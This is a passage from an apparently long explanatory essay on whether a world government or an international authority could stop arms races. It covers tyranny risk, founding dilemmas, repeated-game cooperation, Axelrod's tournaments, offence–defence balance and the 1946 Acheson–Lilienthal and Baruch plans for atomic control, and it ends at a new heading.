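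Somin argues that elections would not make up for this loss. One ballot almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study what their government does. Economists call this rational ignorance. People have more reason to become informed when they choose where to live, because that decision takes effect. Voters already struggle to follow their own country's policies. Under a world government, they would also have to judge policies for the rest of the world, so Americans, for example, would have to judge policies for Africa and China.

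Somin accepts that a world government might let people move more freely by opening the borders inside it. He doubts that it would, because many governments tolerate or enforce barriers to movement within their own territory.

These points count most against a government with wide powers. One that controlled only major weapons could leave taxes, schools and most laws to its member states, and people could still move between them. But neither people nor member states could escape the authority that held the weapons. Somin also expects limited powers to grow. Central governments have gained power over time in the United States, Canada and Australia, and governments have often broken constitutional limits during crises.

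He then asks readers to imagine a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Somin puts the chance of dictatorship over a century at 37 percent, but that is the chance that democracy survives, and the chance of dictatorship is about 63 percent. As with the risk of nuclear war, the total depends heavily on the annual rate, which nobody can measure for a kind of state that has never existed. Somin's reason to fear a high rate is that most of the world's people have lived in a stable democracy only briefly or never. He compares the world's average level of political development to that of Russia in 1917 or Germany in 1933. Even so, he puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at "far less than 50 percent".

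A monopoly on nuclear weapons would make a dictatorship more dangerous. Governments today have to fear retaliation if they use these weapons. A world government would not, and Somin suggests that a tyrannical one might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others.

### War under another name

A world government could end war between sovereign states and still leave people fighting over who controls it. Kenneth Waltz, who favoured a system of sovereign states, expected a world government to have its own interests, as national governments do, and to pursue them at the expense of its members. Members harmed by this would have reason to seize control of the government or break away. Einstein accepted a risk of civil war when he proposed that no member should be allowed to leave.

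How destructive such a war would be depends on who held the major weapons when it began. If the regions had really disarmed, rebels would start with rifles and improvised weapons, while the government would have all the major ones. But if part of the government's own forces joined the rebels and took warheads with them, the world would again contain two hostile nuclear powers. Wendt finds the same weakness in Hobbes's argument. A sovereign's soldiers and police are armed and could threaten each other, and there is no higher power to stop them.

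Measures against civil war can make tyranny more likely. The American theologian and political thinker Reinhold Niebuhr feared that a world government formed before its peoples had enough in common would have to rule by authoritarian means. Spreading power among the regions can instead make civil war more likely. Wendt suggests that a world state could keep national armies and ask them to carry out its enforcement, perhaps as NATO does with its members' forces. Those armies could resist a tyrant, but they could also fight each other.

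### Designs that divide power

The political theorist Daniel Deudney denies that people must choose between anarchy and a single ruler. *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney, 1995) describes the American union between 1787 and 1861 as a different arrangement, which he calls "negarchy". The member states gave up too much autonomy to count as fully sovereign, but the union had no monopoly of legitimate force over them. The union's founders feared that North America would split into rival blocs. Deudney argues that the arrangement addressed the threats of both war with other states and despotism at home.

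Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, extends the idea to the whole world. He argues that technology has enlarged the area within which people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy. The mutual restraints he prefers to a world state would be a form of world government. Luis Cabrera, a scholar of world government who interviewed him, describes one possible restraint, a global agency that controls part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons. If a state could not launch without the agency, and the agency had no missiles of its own, neither could attack alone.

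Shared launch codes would do more to prevent a first strike than to stop an arms race, because they would control the weapons that states had declared but not those built in secret. A state under attack and its enemies might also doubt that the agency would release the state's codes in time, which would weaken deterrence. Craig, who considers a monopoly of force indispensable, contrasts Deudney's plan with an authoritative world state. The American precedent gives some support to both men, since mutual restraint among states that had fought a revolution together lasted for more than seventy years but ended in a civil war.

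Other designs rely on federal and democratic institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Pogge would give central bodies final authority in some fields, with the means to enforce it, and leave it with states in others. He thinks this will become possible only when most states are stable democracies. The political theorist David Held proposed a global parliament, an international criminal court, the demilitarisation of states and a guaranteed income for every person. A parliament would give people some control over the enforcer, and states with real powers could organise resistance if that control failed. Both protections depend on the kind of constitutional limits that Somin expects to erode.

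Wendt answers the fear of despotism by comparing a world state with the present system. Sovereign states already kill people in other countries who cannot hold them to account, and he cites the civilians the United States killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even a world state with weak elections might be more accountable to those people. This reply is strongest for people in weak countries and weaker for citizens of a secure democracy, who would risk protections they already have.

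### Weighing tyranny against a race

A calculation with hypothetical values shows how much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting. Let t be the probability that a world government becomes tyrannical. The government is worth R if it works and Y if it becomes tyrannical, so its average value is (1 − t)R + tY. This is better than a mutual arms race, worth P, when t is below (R − P)/(R − Y).

With R=3, P=1 and Y=−17, the limit is 2/20, or 10 percent. If the race is likely to end in catastrophe and is worth −7, the limit rises to 10/20, or 50 percent. Making tyranny much worse pushes both limits down:

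| | Race worth 1 | Race worth −7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tyranny worth −17** | 10% | 50% |
| **Tyranny worth −997** | 0.2% | 1% |

Two people can therefore agree on the probability of tyranny but disagree about world government. Suppose both accept Caplan's figure of 25 percent and value tyranny at −17, so that a world government is worth −2 on average. If one values the arms race at 1 and the other values it at −7, only the second should accept a world government.

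Much of the disagreement is about how bad the race would be. Russell and Einstein thought that continued anarchy would probably lead to a nuclear war. Caplan thinks people have usually exaggerated the dangers of their time, and that doing nothing has often turned out better than drastic action. He grants that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. But he suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make Y very low.

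The formula compares a world government only with a race. A critic who expects states to restrain each other without an enforcer would compare world government with that better alternative. If the alternative is worth 2, the limit falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. The formula also leaves out the chance that a race produces a tyrant. If a race had a 10 percent chance of ending with one state ruling all the others, an outcome also worth −17, the race would be worth −0.8 instead of 1, and the limit would rise to 19 percent.

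### The problem of founding

Even people who would accept these risks have to explain how rivals could create the authority. Suppose A and B agree to hand their nuclear weapons to it. Each does better by keeping its weapons, whatever the other does, so they face the prisoner's dilemma again. A penalty for keeping them would make handing them over the better choice, but the authority cannot impose one on a great power before receiving the weapons.

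Wendt credits Kavka with seeing a weakness in Hobbes's argument for a sovereign. Hobbes gave people a reason to obey an existing state, but people without a state might each be afraid to disarm first, even if they would all gain by creating one. Two rivals who trusted each other enough to take that risk would hardly need an authority to make them disarm. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports that Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two leading American thinkers on international politics in the early Cold War, thought a world state was logically necessary but could not explain how the rivals would agree to one.

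### One act of trust or many small ones

Supporters can reply that founding a world government takes trust only once. Rousseau thought that if Saint-Pierre's league of European princes existed "for a single day", it would last forever, because its members would see how much they gained. A treaty without an enforcer could fail in any year. If the parties have a 99 percent chance of keeping it each year, it has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years. An attempt to found a world government with a 90 percent chance of success would have better odds, as long as the new government never failed.

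Rivals whose leaders trust each other might still want an enforcer, because those leaders may have much less confidence in each other's successors. They could also agree that the treaty founding a world government takes effect only when every nuclear power has signed, so that nobody loses by signing first.

The dilemma recurs when states hand over their weapons to the world government, because any state could hide some of its warheads. This requires far more trust than an ordinary treaty, since a state that cheats would face rivals who have just disarmed. If the payoff for being cheated is −1,000 instead of 0 in the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a state should hand over its weapons only if it is more than 99.8 percent sure that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better to keep its weapons even if it is certain that its rival will disarm.

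Transferring power in stages would reduce how much each state risks at once. A and B could each hand over a tenth of their weapons and continue only after checking that the other had done the same. A state that was cheated would still have nine tenths of its arsenal after the first step. The authority would meanwhile acquire weapons, inspectors and experience.

The later steps would be much more dangerous than the early ones. Ten hidden warheads matter little when each side has a thousand, but could be decisive when the other side has none. At some point the strongest member must also allow the authority to become stronger than it is.

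The European Union is the most encouraging example of gradual union. Caplan wrote in 2008 that the peoples of Western and Central Europe had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. He thought other regions might copy them, and that the resulting unions might merge into a world government over a few centuries. Wendt says that a completed European Union extended to the whole world would be a world state, and that memories of two world wars helped Europe integrate. But the case for an enforcer depends on states giving up their weapons and their right to leave, and the European Union has not required either. France has kept its nuclear weapons, and Britain was free to leave in 2020.

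A union that starts with friendly states can also frighten the states outside it. In 1949 Clarence Streit formed the Atlantic Union Committee, which proposed a federation of democracies that other countries could join as they became democratic. The Soviet leadership saw this as a plan to strengthen the bloc opposing the Soviet Union. Somin worries instead that voters might not notice a world state that grew gradually out of existing institutions and was never called one. Opposition would then be harder to organise under the same gradual approach that makes a world state easier to found.

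### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt thinks a world state will form whether or not anyone plans it. He guesses it will take 100 to 200 years, though his theory does not depend on the date.

Two pressures drive the process. The first is the growing vulnerability of states to each other's weapons, which they keep improving out of fear. The other is what Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to accept them as having rights and standing of their own. A powerful state can deny this to weaker ones, but they will keep resisting, and the cost of suppressing them rises as weapons spread. Wendt describes five stages, each of which leaves a problem that pushes states towards the next:

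1. In a system of states, all treat each other as enemies and may try to destroy each other.
2. In a society of states, they accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has a duty to help the victim of an aggressor.
4. Under collective security, they defend each other, but any member can still leave and rearm.
5. In a world state, they give up the right to use force on their own, and a common authority can make them comply.

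States may skip stages or slip back. Wendt claims only that no stage before the last is stable in the long run.

This is a reply to Kavka because the players' preferences change. Wendt accepts that self-interested states may prefer a nuclear standoff to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. But he expects states that recognise and defend each other to develop a common identity. A state that identifies with its rival gains less by exploiting it, and once T falls below R, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Such states would still have a reason to create an authority, because without one their rights would depend on each other's goodwill, and a hostile government could replace a friendly one.

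The great powers are the main obstacle, since they already enjoy most of the benefits of recognition and can ignore the demands of others. Wendt expects this to change as small states and groups obtain more destructive weapons and smaller powers join to form new great powers. He cites North Korea and al-Qaeda as early signs. But a threatened great power could respond by arming further, and Wendt says new blocs might set off arms races.

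Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, disputes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt is a leading constructivist, and constructivists hold that the effects of anarchy depend on how states understand it. Shannon argues that if people can change those understandings, they can also choose not to build a world state. Wendt had already accepted that people affect the path and speed of the process, but he denied that they could stop it for good. Similarly, Fischer notes in a thesis that the people involved in the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 had little reason to expect the territorial state to become the dominant form of political organisation.

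The theory is also hard to disprove. Wendt treats every reversal as temporary, and admits that nobody can confirm the final stage before it arrives. As evidence he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. This striking decline does not show that the number will fall to one. If it continued at the same average percentage rate, it would take roughly another 2,000 years to reach a single state. The number also rose during the twentieth century as colonies became independent. Wendt counts this in his favour because peoples who have won recognition can join a larger union freely, so he treats both unification and break-up as support for the theory.

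Critics also doubt that a world state could hold together without outsiders, because nations have usually defined themselves partly against other nations. Wendt replies that a world state could define itself against its own violent past, as modern Germany does against the Nazi state. An essay for the World Government Research Network objects that people in such a world would have nothing to devote themselves to or make sacrifices for. This objection is about the kind of life a world state would offer, and it matters to the argument from arms races only if living that way would lead people to break the state up.

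Timing is a more serious problem for anyone worried about a present arms race. A world state that forms in 150 years can't stop states from building dangerous weapons in the next ten. Wendt compares the process to a puppy growing into a dog unless disease or death interrupts it, and a nuclear war could interrupt the formation of a world state. Wendt also suggests that a regional nuclear war might become one of the painful shared memories that encourage unification, but this is the kind of disaster that supporters want a world government to prevent.

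### Founding by conquest or threat

Conquest avoids the founding dilemma because it does not need the consent of rivals. The American political theorist James Burnham thought a world state could arise only through conquest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rousseau believed only a revolution could establish a European federation, and feared that it would "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages". Russell's threat of war against the Soviet Union was meant to achieve the result of conquest without fighting.

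The plan makes the arms race more intense while it lasts, because a state that expects an ultimatum has good reason to build weapons faster or to strike before its enemy is ready. If the plan succeeds, the victor has to govern people who never agreed to its rule, and will probably need more force to do so than a government founded by consent. Wendt expects such an empire to break up unless the conqueror eventually treats the conquered as equals. He also concedes that belief in an inevitable world state could be used to excuse war against those who resist it, and compares this to how Nazis and Bolsheviks used their faith in history to justify their crimes.

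A technological lead might make conquest quicker. Bostrom has suggested that a nation or bloc with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence could subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would let others obtain the technology before its owner could reorder world politics. His argument depends on how fast rivals could catch up, and a state that feared they could catch up might attack early.

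The calculation should include the risk that founding a world government starts a war, as well as the risk that the government becomes a tyranny. If R=3 and a world government has a 5 percent chance of becoming a tyranny worth −17, it is worth 2 on average once it exists, compared with 1 for the race. If founding it also carries a 5 percent chance of a war worth −17, the plan is worth 1.05 on average. With a 6 percent chance of war, the plan is worth 0.86, less than the race.

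## The case for cooperation without an enforcer

Some critics of world government reply that rivals do not need an enforcer if they expect to keep dealing with each other. A state that builds a weapon gains from it once, but its rival can respond by building in every later round, and the state can lose more from that than it gained. This approach also avoids the problem of founding a common authority, because no state has to hand over its weapons to one first.

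### Why repetition changes the game

Suppose A and B play the running example every year with no fixed end, and each learns what the other did before choosing again. A payoff next year is worth only a fraction of the same payoff now, and this fraction is called the discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today. A payoff of x every year forever, starting now, is worth x/(1 − δ), or 10x if δ is 0.9.

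Now suppose B follows a strategy called grim trigger. It shows restraint until A builds, and then builds for ever. If A always shows restraint too, it gets R every year, worth R/(1 − δ). If A builds, it gets T once. B builds from the next year on, so A does best to keep building as well, and gets P every year after that. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

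δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running example the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state gets 30 in total from lasting restraint and 14 from cheating. At 0.4, it gets 5 from restraint and about 5.7 from cheating, so it cheats. B's threat is credible without an enforcer because once each state expects the other to build, building is the best reply for both.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose each state must choose between grim trigger and building every year regardless. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

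| | B uses grim trigger | B always builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always builds** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each state now does best by matching the other, and both prefer mutual restraint. Jervis likewise treats an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma much like a stag hunt. A should risk restraint if it thinks the chance that B uses grim trigger is above one in 17, because the loss from a year of being cheated is small compared with the gain from decades of cooperation.

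The confidence A needs depends on S. The threshold formula leaves S out because it assumes that A already knows B's strategy. If S is −1,000 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 98 percent sure of B. Repetition therefore helps much less when a state might not recover from being cheated.

### The folk theorem and the last round

Grim trigger is only one of many strategies that can sustain cooperation. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium with any average payoffs they could produce between them, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others did their worst. Game theorists call this general result the folk theorem because many of them knew it before anyone published a proof.

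In the running example, each state can guarantee itself 1 a year by always building, so an average of 3 each is possible. The two states could also both show restraint in odd years and let A alone build in even years, which would give A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B accepts this because resisting would start a race worth only 1 a year. Cooperation without an enforcer can therefore be very unequal.

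The theorem also does not predict that states will cooperate, because racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient they are. Neither state gains by stopping alone. Two states that have always raced need a way to change each other's expectations, such as a treaty or a visible first step.

A known last round causes a different problem, because nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both states build. Both can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by building in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, thinks this objection has limited importance between states, because governments generally don't know when the last round will come. People also cooperate in games with a known end, as the two players in RAND's hundred-round experiment sometimes did. But if both sides expect a technology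 to settle their rivalry by a particular date, they would have a known last round.

### Three ways retaliation can fail

The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. If T is 20 instead of 5, the discount factor must be at least 17/19, or about 0.895. A state with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep the original agreement comfortably but break this one. (With T at 20, two states would in theory do better still by taking turns to build alone, for an average of about 10 each. A state that had just won a large lead seems unlikely to give it back when its turn ended.)

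Retaliation can also come too late. Suppose A's breach stays hidden, so that A collects T for k years before B responds. Cheating is then worth T for k years and P for ever after, and restraint is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

At a discount factor of 0.9 in the running example, a breach may stay hidden for six years, since 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53. It may not stay hidden for seven, which gives about 0.48. If T is 20, B must respond after a single year. Patience and inspection can partly substitute for each other, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the limits are 68 years and 11 years. (Inspection has costs of its own, which lower the value of R.)

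The third danger is that the contest ends before the punishment arrives. If it has a chance h of ending for good each year, the effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). With δ at 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of ending, the factor falls to 0.81. That is still well above 0.5, but cooperation now holds only if a breach stays hidden for no more than three years, instead of six. When T is 20, even a 1 percent chance of ending makes cooperation fail, because it lowers the factor from 0.9 to 0.891, just below the threshold.

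This calculation assumes that the contest is equally likely to end whatever the states do. But a state that cheats might end it by gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose A cheats and has a chance d of gaining a permanent lead worth 5 a year, and otherwise ends up in a race worth 1 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worth 14 + 36d, which exceeds the 30 from restraint if d is above 44 percent. If the permanent lead is worth 20 a year, a chance of just over 9 percent is enough.

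Greater patience helps little here. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 moves those two limits only to about 49 and 10 percent, because a more patient state also values a permanent lead more. This is the strongest reply to the argument from repetition, and it applies most to technologies that people expect to give a decisive advantage.

Oye makes a similar distinction without the arithmetic. A repeated game requires payoffs that stay roughly the same from round to round. Decisions about military budgets come close to meeting this condition, since a rival can adjust its spending the next year. When offence is dominant, a surprise attack is more like a game played once, because it changes what both sides can do afterwards.

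In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that standard repeated-game models leave out how arms and knowledge accumulate. In their model, a laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology while the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain can hold without an enforcer because shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Continuing payments instead of shared knowledge may not work, because a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer has a reason to pay, and the laggard can foresee this. When being first brings large rewards, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

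### Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger makes the algebra simple but would be a reckless policy, because one false alarm would end cooperation for ever. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement would have only about a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty years. The best-known evidence for a milder strategy comes from the American political scientist Robert Axelrod. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (1981), he asked when self-interested players would cooperate without a central authority. He modelled a population whose members meet in pairs to play the repeated game.

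He also ran two computer tournaments, which are central to *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006), first published in 1984. He invited specialists to submit programs that would choose each move based on the game so far. The first tournament had fourteen entries, plus a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as the running example. The program with the highest average score won.

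Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It averaged 504 points a match, while two players who always cooperated would have scored 600 each. Axelrod published the results, invited new entries and received 62. This time each round had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan around a known ending. Tit for tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won before.

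Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four traits: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and other players can easily work out what it is doing. It cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, but it won because it drew many opponents into cooperation that gave both sides high scores. The strategy would appeal less to a government that cares more about staying ahead of its rival than about how well it does itself.

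Axelrod also found that small clusters of tit-for-tat players can establish themselves in a population that mostly defects. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gets 30 against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a constant defector, while defectors get 10 from each other. The tit-for-tat player does better than the defectors once just under 5 percent of its encounters are with other tit-for-tat players. This is encouraging for a large population but less relevant to two or three great powers, which cannot choose to deal mainly with more cooperative ones.

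The tournament results depended partly on which programs entered. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it, but came 24th in the second. More importantly for arms races, every program detected each defection immediately, and no single defection could eliminate a program. Tit for tat also requires more patience than grim trigger, because its punishment is milder. If both players use tit for tat and one defects once, that player then receives T and S alternately. Steady cooperation is at least as good for that player only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds in the running example.

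Mistakes do serious damage to tit for tat. If B mistakes A's restraint for building, B retaliates, A retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating. Each then averages about 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave both building every round. If mistakes keep occurring, however rarely, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend equal time in each of the four cells of the table and average 2.25 a round.

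A more generous version forgives some apparent breaches at random. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state can overlook one in four without giving its rival a reason to cheat. Cheating once gains the rival 2 now, but it loses 3 next year if the state retaliates. With a 75 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is worth about 2.03 today, only slightly more than the gain. If the rival had more to gain from cheating, the state would have to forgive much less often.

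### Taylor's reply to Hobbes

In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor interpreted Hobbes's case for a sovereign as a claim about a prisoner's dilemma and objected that people living near each other play it many times. If they value the future enough, and each cooperates only while enough others do, they may keep order without a sovereign. Taylor also thought that states weaken habits of voluntary cooperation, so people need the state more the longer they live under it. A world government might similarly leave its members less able to restrain each other if it collapsed.

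Hobbes himself recognized that concern for reputation gives people a reason to keep their promises. He has a "fool" argue that breaking a promise is sometimes reasonable, and replies that nobody who does so can expect others to keep him in their alliance. But he did not think this concern was enough to protect everyone without a common power.

Taylor later argued that stateless order depends on community, with shared beliefs and direct dealings across many parts of life. Rival great powers have some of what this requires, since they are few and cannot move away from each other, but they share far fewer beliefs than villagers do. They also have to worry that one of them will acquire the means to defeat all the others at once, which villagers usually do not. Taylor's argument therefore refutes the claim that order always needs a sovereign, but leaves open whether states can do without one when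 they compete over a particular weapon.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

For Jervis, the answer depends largely on two features of military technology. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The other is whether a state's defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. He combines them into four possible worlds:

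| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. States arm and strike first even if they want only safety. | States still alarm each other, but can often all be reasonably secure. |
| **They look different** | States can arm without alarming others, but aggression may succeed. | The safest case. An aggressor gives itself away by what it builds. |

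A strong defence lowers T, because a lead in weapons is worth less, and raises S, because the victim of a breach can hold out. If T falls from 5 to 4 in the running example, the threshold for grim trigger falls from one half to one third.

Arms races also slow down by themselves when a state can offset each dollar of its rival's offensive spending with less than a dollar of defence, because each response is smaller than the one before. If each side answers an increase with one half as large, then after an initial increase of 100, the combined increase levels off at 200. If each answers with more than the other has just added, the race has no natural end.

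Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter more than the balance itself. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage in the First World War, but before 1914 European leaders had expected short, decisive wars in which the side that moved first would win. Jervis suggests that if leaders had known that defence was stronger, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and could have done so without giving the other side more reason to strike.

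Nuclear weapons have a similar effect when each side can retaliate after a surprise attack. Jervis thinks missiles on submarines are especially good for stability. A state can use land-based missiles to retaliate against cities or to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so a rival cannot tell which is intended. Submarine missiles are of little use against other submarines, so each side can add more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. He acknowledges that this advantage shrinks if leaders think they can fight a limited nuclear war, or if they treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve.

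The distinction between offence and defence is often hard to draw. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could only shoot down planes that came within range, but without them Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973. The British foreign secretary John Simon replied to such doubts that practical people could still recognise clear cases of each, even without a sharp line between them. Jervis takes a similar view. Fortifications are mostly defensive because they cannot move, while weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. This makes restraint harder in any technology that is most useful when nobody knows about it, since secrecy also delays retaliation.

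### Stakes, numbers and control

Oye groups the conditions for cooperation into the payoffs, the importance of future dealings (which he calls the "shadow of the future") and the number of players. He warns against assuming that every conflict is a failure to cooperate. Some rivals race because they prefer racing, as in the game Deadlock, and others keep an agreement because they never wanted to break it. A treaty that banned a weapon nobody found useful would therefore be poor evidence that rivals can restrain each other when they are tempted to cheat.

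Repetition also has mixed effects outside the prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, it gives each side a reason to build a reputation for reliability. In chicken, it may instead encourage stubbornness, because a state that refuses to give way now may frighten its rival into giving way later. Oye thinks a credible policy of responding in kind can offset this, since the prospect of repeated collisions makes stubbornness less attractive.

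States can change some of these conditions themselves. Buying defensive weapons reduces what a state could gain by launching a surprise attack and makes its rival less afraid of one. Publicising an agreement makes it more embarrassing to break. States can also link a dangerous one-off decision to an ongoing relationship, for example by threatening to retaliate in trade. Such steps can be risky, because a state that makes itself less able to exploit others may also become easier to exploit.

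Cooperation usually becomes harder with more players. A larger group takes longer to agree on terms and is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot detect cheating. Punishment also becomes less precise. If one of twenty states builds a weapon and the others respond by building it too, they punish everyone, and the agreement collapses. Oye recommends collective arrangements that define violations clearly and direct the penalty at the violator. In the concluding essay of the collection that Oye introduced, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue that international institutions can support reciprocity between states without replacing it with rule from above.

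Limiting an agreement to fewer parties can help, but only for some technologies. Two countries can open their markets to each other and shut out the rest. But an embargo on a critical technology fails if a single outside supplier sells it. An agreement not to develop a weapon has the same weakness if a state outside the agreement can build the weapon alone.

Reciprocity also requires governments to control their own policies. Arms manufacturers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when a rival has cancelled its own. A government may find it easier to win support for a permanent build-up than for one that stops and starts depending on what a rival does. Leaders in their final term may also care less about future rounds, so a state's discount factor can fall after an election or as one approaches.

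George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, in the same collection, studied arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war. They also tested how well tit for tat copes when states misread each other or fail to carry out their own policies. According to Oye, their analysis stresses these two problems along with the payoffs. Repetition therefore gives governments an opportunity for restraint, but to use it they have to read each other and carry out their own policies well enough.

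### Why a long future can delay agreement

Most of this theory is about whether states will keep to an agreement whose terms are already set. The political scientist James Fearon objected in "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (1998) that states must first agree on the terms. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But they also bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for longer, and each may hold out in the hope that the other will concede.

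Suppose A and B can choose between two agreements. One gives A 3.5 a year and B 2.5, and the other gives them the reverse. Until they agree, they race and get 1 each a year. B could accept 2.5 now or wait n years for 3.5. Waiting is better if δ^n is above 0.6, where δ is B's discount factor, provided that A then gives in. B would be willing to race for up to four years to get the better terms if δ is 0.9, and for up to fifty if it is 0.99.

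Both agreements would be easy to enforce at either discount factor, so the delay comes entirely from the bargaining. Fearon's argument is less damaging when one division of the gains is obvious, such as equal limits for equal powers, and more serious when one side wants to keep its lead while the other wants parity. A dangerous technology may also improve during the delay, and T may be too high for the agreement to hold by the time the parties reach it.

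### Conditions for cooperation

The case for cooperation without an enforcer is stronger for technologies that meet more of the following conditions. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, though not for the absence of the first. For example, slow detection does less harm when the temptation to cheat is small.

1. Each side prefers joint restraint to a mutual race.
2. A breach brings a limited gain, with little chance of a lead that retaliation cannot undo.
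3. A state that is cheated can survive the breach and still respond.
4. Rivals can discover a breach and answer it while δ^k is at least (T − R)/(T − P).
5. False alarms are rare, and the response to an apparent breach allows cooperation to resume.
6. Defence is at least as strong as offence, and the weapons for each look different.
7. Nobody can foresee a date that will end the contest, and leaders care about what happens after they leave office.
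8. Governments can stop and restart their own programmes in response to what their rivals do.
9. Few actors can build the technology, or the others can punish one violator without abandoning restraint altogether.
10. The parties can agree on terms before the technology makes those terms obsolete.

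## The case for an international authority over one technology

Some technologies meet few of these conditions. A state that cheated by building superintelligence, for example, might gain a lead that no retaliation could undo. Some people think reciprocity is too weak for such a technology and a world government is too dangerous. They have proposed that states give up sovereignty over that technology only. The danger usually comes from a few materials, machines or kinds of work, so a body that controlled those could prevent a race without controlling taxes, borders or ordinary armies. The United States proposed this to the United Nations in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

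### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior official at the American State Department, headed a government committee on the control of atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency in the Tennessee Valley, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking. The State Department published their report in March.

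The consultants first considered a treaty in which states would promise not to make bombs and would admit inspectors. They rejected it because making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making material for bombs, so an inspector in an enrichment plant would have to guess what its owners intended. States would also compete to build large nuclear industries, since each would want to be close to a bomb in case the treaty failed. They also doubted that able scientists would spend their careers policing other people's work.

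The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. The authority's monopoly would make inspection much easier, because an enrichment plant run by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose.

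The consultants gave the authority no army and proposed no punishments. A state could still seize the plants on its own territory, but not secretly, and other states could respond by seizing comparable plants, which the authority would have spread among them. A state that broke the agreement would hope for T but soon get something closer to P. The authority's main role would be to warn states of a violation, and the states themselves would provide any force.

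The consultants thought the authority could "denature" some nuclear fuel, mixing in forms of uranium or plutonium that would make it useless for bombs without a great deal of further processing, and then let states handle the fuel. This assumption turned out to be weak, because weapons experts later concluded that a state could make a bomb even from the plutonium in ordinary power-station fuel. An authority over one technology may have to keep adding to its list of dangerous activities, and each addition takes another activity away from its members.

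### Penalties without a veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for five offences: illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing the authority's property, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state from punishment for these offences.

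In the penalty formula, the consultants had focused on q, the chance of catching a violation, while Baruch wanted to raise F, the penalty. Any of the five permanent members could have used a veto to reduce its own F to zero. But removing the veto would not have made F large, because states would still have had to carry out the punishment, and punishing the Soviet Union could have meant war. Acheson objected that a promise of certain punishment added nothing to the treaty and would make Soviet agreement almost impossible.

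### Who must be exposed first

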